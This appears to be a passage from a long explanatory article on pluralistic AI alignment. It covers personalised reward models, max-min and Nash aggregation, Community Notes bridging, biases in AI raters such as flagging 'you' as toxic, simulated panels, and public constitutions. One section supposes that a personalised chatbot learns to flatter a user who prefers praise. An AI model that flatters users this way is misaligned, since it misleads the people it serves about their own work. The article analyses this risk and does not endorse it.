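A shared reward and personal adjustments to it were fitted to the choices of 200 people from Community Alignment, who typically had about 225 comparisons each. The shared reward correctly predicted about 3 percentage points more of the held-out choices than the existing reward model it started from. The personal adjustments brought no measurable further improvement, even for people with more than 250 comparisons. The result was the same on PRISM, which has much less data per person.

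To check whether the method could find personal tastes at all, the researchers created 60 artificial users with strong and often opposite preferences. In one test, personal rewards predicted 91% of these users' choices, compared with 52% for a shared reward. The method therefore works when tastes are strong and captured by the features it uses. It could still have missed weaker tastes, or ones that the underlying reward model doesn't represent.

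This is consistent with the success of Jury Learning. A rater's harshness is the easiest thing to learn about them, and it helps predict their toxicity ratings. Harshness doesn't affect comparisons, so a model trained on comparisons has to learn which replies a rater likes more than other people do, which is much subtler.

The accuracy reported earlier for personal reward models may also have been too high. Eldagla and colleagues compared their method with LoRe, a well-known one, and its authors told them that a bug in the released data processing had affected LoRe's published accuracy. With the corrected data, LoRe predicted 99.5% of the choices it had trained on but only 61% of new ones, so it had mostly memorised the training choices.

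New users are harder still. When Eldagla and colleagues learned an adjustment from five choices by somebody new, accuracy was 1.2 points lower than with the shared reward alone. Several other methods from 2026 try to make a few choices go further:

- *One Adapts to Any* (2026) trains a reward model to be a good starting point for adapting to new people. In its test on text summaries, each new person supplied 50 comparisons, which is a lot to ask of a casual user.
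- *PerSPL* (2026) uses a person's few comparisons to guess their opinion of other replies, then trains on the guesses it is confident about. This needs no more of the person's time, but a confident mistake can reinforce itself.
- Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, also use how long each choice took, since people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference.

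Sun and colleagues prove that without response times, a simple version of their model can keep mispredicting a new person no matter how many choices it is given. This limit comes from their design, because if people follow the Bradley-Terry formula and the model includes the features that matter to them, ordinary statistical fitting will recover their preferences from enough choices. Response times also need careful handling when people compare chatbot replies, because a slow choice may only mean that the replies were long.

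Most of these methods need data showing which choices came from the same person. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) avoid this requirement during training in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*. For every anonymous comparison, they calculate how the features of the chosen option differ from those of the rejected one, and they find the main directions in which these differences vary. They keep each direction and its opposite, because one person may want more of what another wants less of. A new user answers a few questions, and they give the most weight to the directions that best predict the answers.

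The method predicted new users' preferences better than an earlier one that needed raters' identities. But the tests used simulated tasks such as driving, where users differed over a few known goals like speed and avoiding collisions. Tastes in text may be harder to describe with a few directions.

### Serving the worst-off group

Where one chatbot has to serve everyone, a developer can learn what different groups want and then apply an explicit rule for combining them. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, borrow a rule from egalitarian political theory and choose whatever is best for the group that fares worst:

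maximise over chatbots: the lowest average reward of any group

The data must record which choices came from the same rater, but need not record the rater's group. The method starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the one that best explains their choices, retrains each model on its own raters, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Each step of chatbot training then improves the replies for the group whose reward is lowest at that point.

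In the main experiment, GPT-4 simulated raters from two groups with different tastes. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group was ten times larger, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

The researchers then compared trained chatbots with the untrained one, with GPT-4 also acting as the judge. The max-min chatbot gave the better reply 57.5% of the time by the first group's standards and 60% by the second's. A chatbot trained on a single reward from equal-sized groups scored 56% and 52%. The comparison used 50 prompts, so the difference between the two trained chatbots for the second group amounts to about four prompts.

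The developer has to choose how many groups to look for, and that choice can decide the outcome. If three people with extreme tastes count as a group, the chatbot must please them before anyone else.

### Searching for a reply that nothing beats

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) introduced Nash learning for language models. Given two replies together, the trained model predicts what share of people would prefer each, rather than giving each reply a score. Ordinary anonymous comparisons are enough to train it.

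Training the chatbot then becomes a game between two players, who each propose a reply and try to win the comparison. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, a way of answering that no rival would beat more than half the time. In practice, the chatbot plays against a blend of its current and original versions, which also keeps it from drifting too far from the original.

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the main advantage of Nash learning is that it can handle cyclic preferences, which no set of scores can reproduce. In the earlier cycle of three replies, the equilibrium is to give each reply a third of the time. Nash learning also has better worst-case guarantees than standard RLHF. The original experiments were on summarising text. Training can be erratic, and *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) added a way to stabilise it.

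In Nash learning, a reply that 51% of people prefer to every alternative is an equilibrium, even if the other 49% detest it. Nash learning therefore amounts to majority rule, except where majority preferences form a cycle.

### Approval from both sides

Bridging looks for texts that people approve of despite their usual disagreements. The best-known example is Community Notes on X (formerly Twitter), where volunteers write notes to correct or explain misleading posts and other volunteers rate whether the notes are helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, who built the system at Twitter, predict each rating with this formula:

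rating = μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note)

A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. The constant μ reflects how readily people in general call notes helpful, and i(rater) reflects how lenient this rater is. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint by the note's, each a positive or negative number, so it is positive when they are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The remaining term, i(note), is the part of a note's appeal that neither leniency nor shared viewpoint explains, and only this part determines whether the public sees the note.

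The model infers all these numbers from the ratings, so raters don't have to state their politics. It penalises large values of μ and the two i terms five times as heavily as large viewpoint values, and therefore attributes approval to a shared viewpoint where possible. A note appears if i(note) is at least 0.40 and counts as unhelpful if i(note) is −0.08 or below. Notes with scores in between need more ratings.

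In a survey experiment, people who saw notes chosen this way were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. People who saw notes chosen by the previous rule, which required 84% of raters to approve, were 22% less likely to agree. Republicans found the newly selected notes about 10 points more helpful than the alternatives, and Democrats found them about 3 points more helpful.

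Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared notes from before and after the change. Raters became less divided into two camps but rated one another's notes more negatively. Ten independent judges gave the later notes higher scores on average, but with only 160 notes, the difference could have been due to chance.

This approach limits coverage. According to figures that Bertani and colleagues cite, only about 13% of posts for which someone has written a note ever display one, and it appears an average of 26 hours after the post. Reposts have a half-life of about six hours. If they kept halving at that rate, 95% of the reposting would be over before the note appeared.

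*Community Notes* (2025) objects that bridging favours topics people can agree on and may neglect claims that are plainly false but politically contentious. For example, a correct note about an election result can fail because one side rejects it.

Another choice is how to define a "side". X gives each rater a single viewpoint number, and *Two Fault Lines* (2026) examines whether people also divide along a second line. In the version that Wojcik and colleagues describe, the system also ignores raters who matched the provisional verdict on fewer than 66% of the notes that received one, so it could exclude someone who persistently disagreed. Together with a check on raters' own notes, this rule removed about half of all raters.

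Outsiders can at least inspect these choices because X publishes the code and the ratings. *Request a Note* (2025) reproduced 99.7% of the official verdicts.

### One post, three decisions

Suppose the town forum from the jury example can feature the post about cyclists at the top of the page, leave it in its usual place, or hide it behind a warning. Drivers make up 80% of the raters and all like the post. Cyclists make up the other 20% and all dislike it. A survey asks how good each action would be, from 0 to 1:

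| Action | Drivers (80%) | Cyclists (20%) | Worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature it | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Leave it | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hide it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Nash learning would feature the post, since 80% of people prefer that to either alternative. The max-min rule would hide it, because hiding gives the worse-off group 0.5, more than any other action does.

For bridging, let the forum use the thresholds from Community Notes, with μ at 0.4 and every rater equally lenient. Give drivers a viewpoint of 1 and cyclists a viewpoint of −1. Ignoring the penalties, the model has to satisfy

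drivers: 0.4 + i(post) + f(post) = 1

cyclists: 0.4 + i(post) − f(post) = 0

so i(post) is 0.1 and f(post) is 0.5. The post falls between the two thresholds, and the forum leaves it where it is. A different post that 80% of drivers and 80% of cyclists liked would have an i(post) of 0.4, just enough to be featured, although its overall approval is the same.

The three rules give different results because one selects what most people want, another what the unhappiest group can best live with, and the third what both sides endorse. Collecting more ratings wouldn't settle which rule the forum should use.

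The max-min result is also fragile, for the reason Shirali and colleagues gave. If we subtract 0.5 from each of the drivers' values, their choices stay the same, but they become the worse-off group when the post is hidden, and the rule then recommends leaving it up.

### Should people get different answers?

Personalisation seems to avoid such conflicts by giving each person the reply they prefer, but it can also make a chatbot more flattering. Suppose somebody asks for a review of their business plan and always chooses the version that praises it. A personal reward model would learn how much praise this user enjoys. A shared one may reward praise too, but other people's choices limit this user's influence on it.

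It can also separate audiences. Two neighbours who ask about a plan for a new road might each get a summary that stresses the facts they like, and then have trouble discussing the plan because their summaries describe the road so differently.

The usual reply is to personalise only some things. Length, format and technical level explained many of the disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and a chatbot could adjust these for each user while keeping its assessment of the business plan the same. This would remove much of the danger but not all of it, because a short review has to leave something out, and a user who dislikes criticism may learn to ask for short ones.

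Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that personalising models or adapting them to particular communities is promising. An advantage of adapting to a community is that its members see the same texts and can argue about the rules together.

Methods that use groups risk stereotyping their members. A moderator who gives a jury seat to "a Black woman" may treat whoever fills it as a spokesperson for Black women. Gordon and colleagues try to prevent this by predicting individuals' reactions and showing how much the members of each group differ. Xu and colleagues found that their demographic model did well on datasets where raters' backgrounds predicted their ratings. On the chatbot-safety conversations, where background mattered little, it did worse than a model without its special structure.

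Predicting people's reactions from their own past ratings is fairer and usually more accurate than predicting them from traits such as age and gender. Raj found that six traits, including age, education and politics, explained almost none of the variation in how people used PRISM's scale. But a company then has to keep a record of each person's reactions, which may reveal more about them than their age and gender would.

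These alternatives don't settle what to do about texts that everyone can see. The forum could hide the post about "pests in Lycra" only from people who are likely to object, which would spare many cyclists from reading it. But drivers would still read it, and it could affect how they treat cyclists on the road.

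## Do AI raters and written rules avoid the problem?

Jury Learning, bridging and most of the other alternatives still begin with people rating texts, which is slow and expensive. Developers increasingly have AI models do the rating instead, often by following a written list of principles.

Using AI raters and using written rules are two separate changes. An AI model can replace people in answering a question, such as whether a comment is toxic, without any new rules. People can also apply written rules, as OpenAI's contractors did for InstructGPT. Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic has used for its Claude models, combines the two. The developer writes a "constitution" of principles such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". An AI model uses them to choose one reply from each pair, and the developer trains the chatbot on these choices instead of human ones. *AI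 Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model uses only one of the principles for each comparison.

Each change deals with some of the five assumptions and moves others elsewhere:

| Assumption | With an AI rater | With written rules |
|---|---|---|
| Stable reactions | Largely true until the developer changes the model | Raters can still apply a rule differently on different days |
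| Differences that are only noise | One model gives every rating, so the data no longer show disagreement | People disagree about which rules to have and which matter most |
| Text that suffices | The model can read more context, but may use it badly | A rule can mention context, but the rater still has to see it |
| Raters who represent | Depends on the text and ratings that shaped the model | Depends on who writes the rules |
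| Reactions that carry moral authority | The score is still a predicted reaction | The rules state directly what a chatbot ought to do |

### Consistent raters, consistent mistakes

AI raters usually give the same answer when they rate the same text again. *"You" Is Not Toxic*, a study from October 2026, had Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 label 60,668 news comments twice, and the label changed on only 2.4% of them. Most of these comments were easy cases, which people would also label fairly consistently.

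The consistency lasts only until the developer changes the model. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without numbering the versions. According to Hartmann and colleagues, researchers used a later version to rescore a well-known set of prompts for testing language models. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%.

A consistent rater also makes the same mistake every time. If a thousand people rate comments, some of their quirks cancel out, but a thousand ratings from one model all share its quirks.

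*"You" Is Not Toxic* found one such quirk using 1.25 million comments from news sites. The researchers counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its human raters had called it toxic. They then gave Haiku the same question and definitions the raters had received. Among comments that weren't toxic by that standard, Haiku flagged 12% of those without "you" or a related word such as "your", and 51% of those with four or more such words. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

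Haiku was stricter than people overall, but that doesn't explain the pattern. The researchers also made seven language models flag only as many comments as the human raters did. Every model still flagged harmless comments with four or more such words at least three times as often as those with none.

This matters to anyone studying how arguments develop, because people say "you" more often deeper in a thread. Among harmless comments, 23% of those that began a thread contained a word like "you", compared with 61% of those six or more replies down. Haiku's labels therefore made toxicity seem to rise by 0.93 percentage points with each level of a thread, while in the human labels it fell by 0.12 points. When the researchers changed "you" to the third person throughout a sample, about two thirds of the false rise disappeared.

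A simplified example from the paper shows how this works. Suppose 10% of comments are toxic at every level of a thread. An AI rater catches 80% of them. It also wrongly flags 5% of the harmless comments at the top of the thread, and one percentage point more at each level down. The share it flags is

top of the thread: 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 5% = 12.5%

six levels down: 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 11% = 17.9%

so the discussion appears to get nastier when it doesn't. Checking the rater's overall agreement with people wouldn't reliably reveal the problem. The paper proves that on these news comments, even a rater with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.9 could report anything from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65.

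Three obvious fixes made the error worse. The false rise grew when Haiku was told that addressing someone isn't toxic in itself, and also when it was allowed to reason for longer. Showing it the previous comment, which should have made clear that "you" was part of a reply, increased the error among replies from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level.

The human labels are an imperfect standard, though, because the raters saw each comment on its own. No rater called "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child" toxic. Haiku flagged it, and the comment is hard to read as anything but an insult. Some of the errors counted against Haiku may therefore have been made by the raters.

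But missing context probably doesn't explain the trend. About 9,900 of the replies had ratings from the study by Xenos and colleagues, whose raters saw the previous comment. Those ratings also fell slightly with depth, by 0.13 points per level, while Haiku's ratings rose by 1.92 points per level when it saw the previous comment too. A participant knows much more than the previous comment, so a comparison with people who had read the whole thread would be stronger evidence.

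### One score as label, filter and examiner

An error in one rating tool can spread when researchers use the tool for several jobs. Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers that used or studied the rating tool Perspective. Of these, 83 used it as a baseline for research on detecting toxic or hateful text, and 50 were social science papers that used it to measure online discussion. Another 29 used it to filter training text for language models, and 61 used it to test the models. The remaining 18 were critiques.

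Suppose the score rates harmless sentences in a dialect as rude, as Perspective did with African American English. A developer who filters training text with it removes many of these sentences, so the finished language model rarely writes in that dialect. When the developer tests the model with the same score, its output gets low toxicity ratings, and the developer concludes that the filter worked. The test can't detect the filter's error because it makes the same one.

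Researchers also trained new classifiers using Perspective's scores as labels, then evaluated the classifiers by how closely they matched Perspective. A classifier that corrected one of Perspective's errors would therefore have scored lower.

Hartmann and colleagues documented how common these uses were but didn't measure how much they increased the errors. Replacing Perspective with a newer AI model wouldn't break the loop if the same model still labelled, filtered and tested. Some newer tools, such as Llama Guard, let the user define harmful content in the prompt. This makes the definition easier to change, but it leaves the choice to whoever writes the prompt. Hartmann and colleagues also warn that people track prompt versions no better than Jigsaw tracked versions of Perspective.

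### Simulated panels

When developers tell an AI model to answer as many different people, the simulated people have so far been too alike to restore the missing variety. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared simulated answers with real ones from the World Values Survey. On average, the simulated answers had only about 24% of the real standard deviation. If real people typically differ from the average by 2 points on a ten-point scale, simulated people would differ by about half a point.

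Imitating particular individuals doesn't solve this. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a very large study of "digital twins", AI models that each imitate one real person. The twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of 164 outcomes, and the correlation between a twin's answers and the person's was at most about 0.2, which accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people.

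Models also exaggerate the differences between groups. Occhipinti and colleagues put offensiveness ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. Black raters scored comments 0.05 above the general average, but telling chatbot-style models to answer as a Black person raised their scores by 0.08. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, but telling the models to answer as a woman raised their scores by 0.04.

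Giving a model a profile can erase disagreement within a group. The women who rated the Reddit comment about abortion laws were sharply divided over how offensive it was. When told to answer as a woman, one large version of Llama gave an 84% probability to the lowest offensiveness rating and almost none to the highest.

Simulations are least accurate where people are likely to disagree most. *SimBench* (2025) tested how well language models predict people's answers. Scores fell by 9.9 points when models simulated groups defined by religious practice and by 5.0 for political groups, but only by 1.2 for men and women. The test used questions on which groups differed most, so these drops are probably larger than usual. Even so, a forum that tested a rule about religious jokes on a simulated panel could easily conclude, wrongly, that nearly everyone agreed about it.

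### How much room do rules leave?

Written rules have a different weakness, because somebody has to interpret them. Suppose a person tells a chatbot that they feel tired and can't concentrate. Buyl and colleagues imagine three principles for the reply: be accurate, refer people to experts, and reduce anxiety. A reply that mentions depression, diabetes and brain tumours may be accurate but is unlikely to reduce anxiety. "Just relax and get enough sleep" is calming but could keep a sick person from seeing a doctor. All three principles are sensible, but the list doesn't specify which takes priority.

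Judges face the same difficulty when legal principles conflict, and lawyers call their freedom to decide discretion. To measure how much discretion raters have, Buyl and colleagues had GPT-4o decide which of two replies each of 21 principles favoured. Every pair of replies then belongs to one of three types:

- Consensus: at least one principle favours a reply, and none favours the other.
- Conflict: some principles favour one reply and some favour the other.
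- Indifference: no principle favours either.

Buyl and colleagues applied this method to two public datasets of human choices about safe replies, one from Anthropic and one called PKU-SafeRLHF. The principles conflicted on 15% to 20% of pairs. Where there was a consensus among the principles, the human raters chose the reply it didn't favor 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in PKU's. Buyl and colleagues call this share "arbitrariness".

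That name is rather unfair to the raters, because nobody had shown them the 21 principles, and a "consensus" may consist of one principle that favours a reply and twenty that are indifferent. The measure also depends on how GPT-4o interprets each principle. When GPT-4o was also the rater, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, which isn't surprising because the consensus came from its own judgements. Perspective's double role raises the same problem.

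The comparison of priorities is more informative. When two principles conflict, a rater's choice shows which one the rater put first. Buyl and colleagues ranked the principles by fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these choices, with principles in place of replies. Like a reward model, the ranking combines all the raters' priorities into one.

The researchers then counted how many pairs of principles different raters would put in the opposite order. GPT-4o reversed 35% of pairs relative to the people in Anthropic's data, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reversed 37%. Two unrelated rankings would differ on about 50%. Reward models trained on those people's choices came closer, at 14% and 21%. Some of the chatbots' difference may be reasonable, because the people were asked to judge harm and so gave little weight to helpfulness. These models are also old. But a developer who replaces one AI rater with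 another could change a chatbot's priorities without changing its written rules.

### Asking the public

If rules move the choice of values to whoever writes them, a developer can ask the public to help write them. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region, and screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own after 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, and hateful or irrelevant suggestions, 275 statements remained.

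The researchers used the votes to divide participants into two groups with different opinions, then scored each statement:

consensus = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

A statement that 90% of each group supports scores 0.81. One that 98% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller group support scores only 0.59, even though most participants agree with it. Huang and colleagues set the cut-off at about 0.72 so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own, because they thought this would make training more likely to work.

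About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for disabled people. Huang and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one on each constitution. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test and did equally well at language and maths. It was also more likely to answer some questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, for example, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

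This process improves on ratings because participants voted on what a chatbot should do, so the devout woman who dislikes jokes about her religion could still vote to allow them. But the formula favours statements that both groups accept, so the constitution offers least guidance on the questions that divide them. Huang and colleagues also let the model decide between conflicting principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that the process still involves a kind of majority rule.

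OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared people's judgments with the Model Spec, the company's public rulebook for how its models should behave. About 1,000 people living in 19 countries ranked four replies to each of 5 to 20 sensitive prompts and explained their choices. All of them could read English, and about a third lived in the United States. A reasoning model ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

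The 80% doesn't quite measure support for the rules, since participants never reviewed the rulebook. The reasoning model had already been trained on human preferences, so its judgments may have matched theirs for reasons that aren't in the Spec. Where the model and participants disagreed, researchers and AI models proposed changes to the rules, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI acknowledges that it didn't check the final proposals with participants, and that participants judged replies one prompt at a time, without weighing, for example, a looser rule on erotica against children's safety.

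A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), collected about 15,000 criteria that the same participants had written or rated for 986 prompts, with importance ratings from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, participants favoured both leaving out moral commentary unless the user asked for it and pointing out the drawbacks for women.

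The full dataset keeps such conflicts. A shorter version has at most four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues say that this version often reflects the dominant views. For the question about Senegal, it includes the criterion about effects on gender equality and drops the one asking for no moral commentary.

Hitzig and colleagues turned the criteria back into a single score to compare replies. In the full version, each criterion a reply meets is weighted by its average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated that criterion. A criterion with 16 raters counts twice as much as one with the same average rating but a single rater. The researchers don't claim this is the best formula.

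In a test on new replies with 982 people, individuals preferred the higher-scoring reply only a little over 60% of the time, but the scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs. Explicit criteria make a score easier to understand, but the score still predicts the group's preference better than an individual's.

### What the new methods do better

Anyone who reads a constitution can object to it, as they can with detailed moderation guidelines. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that this makes a constitution much easier to debate than crowdworkers' opaque choices. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* similarly describes the Spec as a public reference point that outsiders can criticise and help improve.

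CoVal has a good example of the advantage. A parent asks for help telling a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. One version of GPT-5 lost a point because it didn't encourage the parent to express unconditional love. Someone who thinks a chatbot shouldn't give that advice can delete the criterion and see whether the model still scores lower. Nobody can do that with anonymous choices. But even when the public can see a rule, the developer still decides which objections to accept.

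AI raters can also read a long thread or a forum's rules before judging each of a million comments, which would take people far too long. Some give very different ratings with this context, like the AI judge that gave chatbot advice lower safety scores when shown a vulnerable user's profile. But the false rise in toxicity grew when Haiku saw the previous comment, so a developer should test whether the extra context improves the ratings.

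Such tests are much easier with an AI rater than with people. To find out whether the word "you" was causing false alarms, the researchers rewrote 24,116 comments and had Haiku label both versions. Hiring people to do this would have been expensive, and anyone who saw both versions might have guessed the experiment's purpose.

A developer can also combine AI and human raters. *"You" Is Not Toxic* proposes a method in which an AI model labels everything and people label a carefully chosen sample. The developer then uses the human labels to correct the overall estimate. In simulations, a thousand human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's false rise. Those labels would have the same faults as any others if people saw the comments without their threads, but it costs far less to have people read the threads for a thousand comments than for a million.
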